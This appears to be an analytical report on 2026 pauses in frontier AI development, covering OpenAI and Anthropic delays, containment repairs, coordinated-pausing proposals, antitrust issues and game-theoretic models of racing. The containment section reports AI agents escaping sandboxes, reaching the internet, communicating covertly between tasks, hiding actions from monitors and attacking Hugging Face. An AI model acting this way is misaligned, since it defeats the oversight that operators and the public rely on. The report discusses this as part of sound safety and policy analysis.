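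Anthropic's most damaging delay may have been an earlier one. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. Anthropic was about seven weeks behind OpenAI on public scores in June, which fits his account. But Anthropic could continue its research while it held the model back, so its public lead may have shrunk more than its actual lead.

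Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November delay, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy the shares. Anthropic's prospectus warned that its safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

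Some sceptics think the pauses set OpenAI and Anthropic back so little because the companies changed little. Some Chinese commentators quoted by 刘 suspect that safety could become a standard excuse for training runs that perform badly, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety pause from a failed run. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, since outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts. But its author believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A statement in a prospectus is better evidence than a blog post, though it doesn't establish how much the delay changed.

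### Containment came first

Most of the repairs OpenAI has described are to containment, the barriers and monitors that limit what a model can do regardless of its aims. An alignment repair changes the model so that it no longer attempts the harmful action. A developer can finish repairing containment and still have a model that would attack someone if it escaped.

In August OpenAI isolated its research work more strictly from the internet and other internal networks, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to stop the run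 unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. A misbehaving model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the detectors first flag it.

The August repairs evidently left gaps, since a research model reached the internet on September 20. OpenAI then moved frontier training and evaluation into environments cut off from the internet, as described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. They escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

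One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Its maintainers had fixed the source code in February without realising the flaw was a security risk, and had not released a new version. OpenAI's tests therefore also helped people outside the company, including its competitors.

OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. That leaves open whether a more capable model could find a harder route.

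Outside reviewers had also found weaknesses. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had done earlier in the year. One vulnerability would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of the evidence that the repairs work therefore still comes from OpenAI.

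OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it resumed training after the second halt 73 days later, on October 1. It spent that time mainly on containment, which is probably easier to repair than alignment, and kept training some of its frontier models for much of the period. If it had stopped all training until it trusted its containment, a rival seven weeks behind would have caught up before OpenAI restarted.

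### Did anyone repair the model?

OpenAI now applies its main alignment methods at more stages of RL training, rewards models for being honest about what they have done, and tries to stop them from exploiting flaws in its grading. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

Astra did well in the tests that followed. In one, a safety system blocked one of the model's actions, and the researchers watched whether it would stop, look for a safer method or try to get around the block. Astra never tried to get around it. It also never attacked the surrounding systems in OpenAI's hacking tests.

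Astra's alignment can't owe much to the pause, though. OpenAI describes it as the result of several long-running projects, some of which changed the pre-training stage, and Astra's pre-training must have come well before August. Astra is also a different model from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so its results don't show that OpenAI fixed those. Less than four weeks after Astra came out, OpenAI halted the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the new model had behaved badly.

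The long-running model from early summer is a better example of a pause that led to an alignment repair. OpenAI stopped using it because of specific failures, turned those failures into tests, changed the model's training, and only then let staff use it again. But the halt covered limited internal use of one model, so the company could wait for a fix, which it might not be able to do with its whole frontier programme.

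Anthropic's delay includes both kinds of repair. On the security side, the company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, and it has built restricted computing clusters meant to keep outsiders from stealing the weights and methods of its most sensitive models. If the clusters work, they'll also slow diffusion, so the security work could make up for some of the time lost to the delay.

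For alignment, Anthropic is improving its RL environments and pre-training data. Before adopting a major new training method, it now checks whether the method would make models harder to monitor. The delay comes at a good time for this work, because pre-training data is much cheaper to change before a run than after it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports Amodei as saying the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. At that point Anthropic can check its security work and test its new methods on smaller models, but it can't learn how the new model behaves without starting the run.

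## Can developers stop together?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone in 2026. A joint stop would gain much more time than a pause by one developer. In the example with developers A, B and C, if all three stopped for the eight months of A's repair, B would be nine months from the danger level at the end of the stop instead of one month, and A would still be ahead.

### A plan from 2023

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out a scheme for such a stop. It has five steps:

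1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds protections.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one the model failed.

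The pause covers training and release, access to similar models already on the market, and the publication of related research. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so participants would have to stop releasing frontier models in that form. Most leading Chinese developers would therefore have to give up their usual way of releasing models.

Alaga and Schuett don't define how dangerous a model must be to fail or which other models count as similar, both difficult questions. In their scheme, a dangerous capability rather than misalignment triggers a pause, though they think much of the scheme would carry over to alignment tests.

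They describe four versions:

| Version | Who tests | Who checks that developers stop | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An auditor | The other developers, who can claim penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
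| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett prefer a contract, a shared auditor or a legal requirement to a voluntary pause. They eventually want a legal requirement, but consider a shared auditor the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept. A contract provides limited assurance because a company can break it and pay the penalty.

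Events in the summer of 2026 came closest to the voluntary version, but no developer is known to have taken its third step and paused solely because of a rival's incident. The shared auditor is more realistic now than in 2023, when Alaga and Schuett thought only one organisation, ARC Evals, could do the job. ARC Evals has since become METR, which reviewed both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. But neither company has publicly promised to stop if METR finds a problem at the other.

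Alaga and Schuett raise several objections to their own scheme. A leader could fake an alarm to hold back its competitors, and if each developer had a different auditor, a developer that was behind could trigger a pause to catch up. In response, they suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. Developers could also train models to pass the tests, though auditors can make this harder by keeping some of the questions secret. Finally, a company could release a different model from the one the auditor tested. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders examined, for example, was not the one OpenAI released.

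Another problem is that some safety work makes models more capable. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Developers that do only safety research during a pause might still make their models more capable. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the data and computing power for such work, but this would also slow efforts to fix misalignment.

They also concede that a pause might give regulators a false sense of security, though they think this worry is overblown, and that repeated alarms could make people ignore a real one. When they wrote, there was no empirical evidence for any of the scheme's benefits.

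### From a letter to a proposed law

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the letter had 1,386 signatories and urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. It therefore asked for the means to slow down later, without asking the signatories' employers to stop now.

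In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

The essay proposed three steps, according to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news report in Diario TI. Companies would accept outside evaluators on their premises. Democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace of AI together. The United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

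On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. If an auditor found that a company was moving too fast for its own safeguards, the accord wouldn't require that company or its rivals to stop.

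In the second part of his essay, published on November 30, Amodei asked for a law. Diario TI lists five elements:

- Frontier companies would assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
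- Outside evaluators would have about the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- An agency would set capability thresholds that a company could not cross without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for them.

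The law would apply only to frontier companies. Individual states could demand more, and the companies would remain liable for harm. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

The waiting period would slow development without stopping it, by an amount that depends on how much the new model would have contributed. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast. With a 90-day wait, the company would spend half of each period working at the old speed and make about 17% less progress. If each new model would triple the speed of research, the loss would be a third. The rule would therefore slow progress more as AI did more of the research, which is when Amodei most wants a limit. Under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the loss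 in the second case would be about 5%.

A company could try to avoid the wait by labeling its capability research as safety work. Tech Trenches makes this objection to Anthropic's voluntary rule, under which Anthropic decides which work is exempt. A company could also build a series of slightly better models, none of which counts as "much more capable". A regulator would have to define both "safety work" and "much more capable".

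Altman and Brockman issued a memo on the same day as Amodei's second essay, and OpenAI also wants all labs to share standards. But by the start of December, no law or binding agreement appeared to limit how fast any developer could advance. California's SB 53 doesn't set such a limit.

### Would an agreement be legal?

Competitors that agree to stop developing their products may break antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett identify Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act as the relevant rules. US courts may decide that public benefit alone does not excuse an anticompetitive agreement.

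In September 2026 a lawsuit challenged an alleged agreement between AI companies to slow down. Officials consider that companies need no antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety, but that doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI. Two companies that share a method for detecting deception can both keep selling as much as before, but if they agree that neither will train a better model until spring, customers lose whatever competition would have brought them by then.

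Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to lower the risk. Each company could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others. A company that finds a dangerous capability could announce the finding without mentioning its plans or urging anyone else to stop. Or an auditor could share the finding, so that competitors never speak to each other directly.

Precautions against antitrust liability make a joint pause harder to achieve. A developer is more likely to stop if it knows that its rivals will stop too, but it may not be able to ask them for that assurance. Governments have exempted other industries from antitrust law on matters of public importance, and could do the same for AI developers. A law ordering every frontier company to stop would also avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute haven't made a private agreement.

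### Who benefits from a joint pause?

Some critics suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown want to protect their position. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei published his second essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and says the industry has been calling itself dangerous and asking for regulation since 2019. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve the company being regulated.

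A joint pause favours whichever developer is ahead. If everyone stops at once, the leader keeps its lead while it repairs its model, so it has less reason to hide the flaw or rush the repair. But its competitors can't overtake it during the pause, however good their safety work is.

Amodei's proposal partly addresses the charge by exempting smaller companies, which spares them the cost of audits. But a small company about to pass the leaders would become a frontier company, and the capability thresholds would then hold it back too. The charge is also hard to reconcile with the companies' other interests, since a slower pace delays the products their investors are paying for.

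Whether companies can misuse an agreement to pause depends more on its terms than on their sincerity. If the leading companies decide when a pause starts and ends, they can use it against competitors. This is harder if an outside body makes those decisions using published tests. Alaga and Schuett add that an agreement shouldn't restrict prices or output in ways that let the participants profit, and that the participants shouldn't retaliate against companies that refuse to join.

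Other critics say Anthropic is doing too little. Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, and in June Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Substack, argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages others to race, and that it could set a good example from second place instead.

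### Restraint without a contract

Two companies that fear the same disaster might both hold back without a formal agreement. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that can each change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace regardless of what the firms do. If either firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

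Whether the firms hold back depends on the risk of racing compared with the profit from getting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh give an example where safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If risk, by their measure, is below 0.5, the firms can't keep to a safe pace permanently. Above 1.0, racing at all times is no longer a stable strategy for both. Between the two values, each firm will race or hold back to match what it expects the other to do.

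At a risk of 0.9, two evenly matched firms are each about 16% better off if both keep to the safe pace than if both race. But a firm with a small lead loses about 1.5% by slowing down if its rival never does. That loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing, even though both firms would gain far more by slowing down together.

Those results assume that each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also model a case where each firm's new models are hidden from its rival until release. A firm that breaks the safe pace then has time to build a lead before the other notices, and it keeps that lead even if the other starts racing. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can therefore hold back only if the delay before release is short enough. The longest delay they can tolerate rises with the risk. If the risk is constant and the other inputs match the example, that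 delay is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6.

Faster detection helps firms sustain the safe pace only when the risk is neither too low nor too high. When the risk is low, they can't sustain it no matter how quickly they would catch each other racing. When the risk is high enough, racing is too dangerous to be worth it, so they can sustain the safe pace however long detection takes.

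AI companies can take months to learn what their rivals have built. While Anthropic held back Mythos, a rival that relied on public releases would have had information up to four months out of date. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove this delay. The evaluators would have to tell the other companies what they see. An evaluator who reports only to the company it inspects may make that company safer, but gives its rivals no reason to hold back.

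Even with transparency, a race remains possible at every length of delay in the model, because a firm that expects its rival to race has reason to race too. The model leaves out harm to people outside the firms. If the firms cared about that harm, they would be more willing to hold back.

### China

The usual objection to an American agreement is that China wouldn't be part of it. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this concern overblown because American developers wouldn't pause long enough for China to catch up meaningfully, export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies, fearing their government's reaction, had less incentive to build frontier models.

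Fear of their government no longer seems to hold Chinese companies back. Alibaba's chief executive, for example, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Chips are still scarce in China, as Zhipu's delays showed. Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, so they could catch up during a pause of years but not one of weeks.

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) disagrees, arguing that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so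 he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China is determined to race anyway, he wants the United States to resume as slowly as it can without losing. Based on the AI Futures Project's own estimate of how long China would take to catch up, the negotiators would have about a year.

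The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and said the next exchange was due by November. The channel could carry a warning between the two countries faster than a press report would, but it doesn't commit either country to act on the warning.

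### When would a government want a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to put safety first. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states equally. A state that puts safety first develops AI more slowly but avoids that danger. It can still reach superintelligence first, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban.

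The result depends mainly on how bad each government thinks losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues measure this cost against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. For two equally capable states, their equations give these thresholds:

| What the winner gets | Uncertainty about who would win | Cost above which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
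|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Low | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Everything | Moderate | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Most of the benefit; the loser keeps 30% | Low | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If they put the ratio between 1.6 and 8.9, each is willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A moratorium becomes easier if the winner gains less or the outcome is harder to predict.

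Roussel and colleagues argue that racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level. Their equations also show that when one state is ahead, the laggard is harder to persuade to pause than the leader. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning an even contest and the other inputs are those of the first row, it accepts a mutual pause at a cost of only 0.4. The laggard accepts one only at 2.8, because a joint pause would probably confirm its defeat. The United States might therefore have to offer China more than a mutual pause, such as a share of the benefits.

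Roussel and colleagues cite statements by leading researchers, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes since 2023 as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. In one poll, 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. But none of this evidence shows how large a loss American or Chinese leaders have in mind, or whether it exceeds the thresholds. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also represents the race as a single decision, so it can't show whether a moratorium would last.

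### The agreement clock

Gan takes up that question in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Suppose the United States and China have both paused while continuing safety research, and either could secretly resume. Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan chose these values for illustration. Both countries prefer a joint pause (2.5) to a race (1.0), but each would do even better by cheating while the other pauses (3.2). If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country resumes and both get 1.0, as in a race. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating no better than complying, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

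Inspectors must detect the cheating country before it catches up with the country that is still pausing. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can close the same gap faster. Inspectors then have less time, and the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring to keep the chance of detection at 32%.

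Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring:

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for them. The leader's visible lead is still as large as it was on the first day, so a government that watched only the lead wouldn't notice that the agreement was about to fail.

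The date moves a good deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

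Matched safety research by both countries makes the joint pause less dangerous, and therefore more valuable to each. Each country then gains more from complying and less from cheating, and can accept more monitoring. This works only if the agreement requires the research and inspectors can verify it.

A 32% chance of detection can deter a country from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start, cheating would succeed about half the time. At Gan's prices, the agreement would be far too expensive for a government that wanted to be nearly certain of catching cheating.

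The agreement is also harder to sustain when the developers have equal computing power. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement with that follower could begin at the baseline cost of monitoring, though one could at half that cost. Two leading American companies are closer to this case than to the main example, but monitoring them should cost less than monitoring a foreign power, since evaluators can work inside both and a US court can order them to hand over records.

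Some of Gan's assumptions matter more than the exact month, such as the assumption that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival catches up. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating.

The agreement also depends on the leader being willing to restart if it catches the follower breaking it. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the simulation, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the simulation starts from a much lower risk, 25% for a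 single developer at full speed, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lapses almost at once.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a pause from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. That is more than three times as long as the pause Gan's main example allows. If the agreement also stopped the follower's computing power from growing, the time available to catch a cheater would stop shrinking. Export controls already slow that growth in China, but China would presumably demand a matching limit on American computing power. Amodei's proposed law would restrict models by their capability rather than limit computing power.
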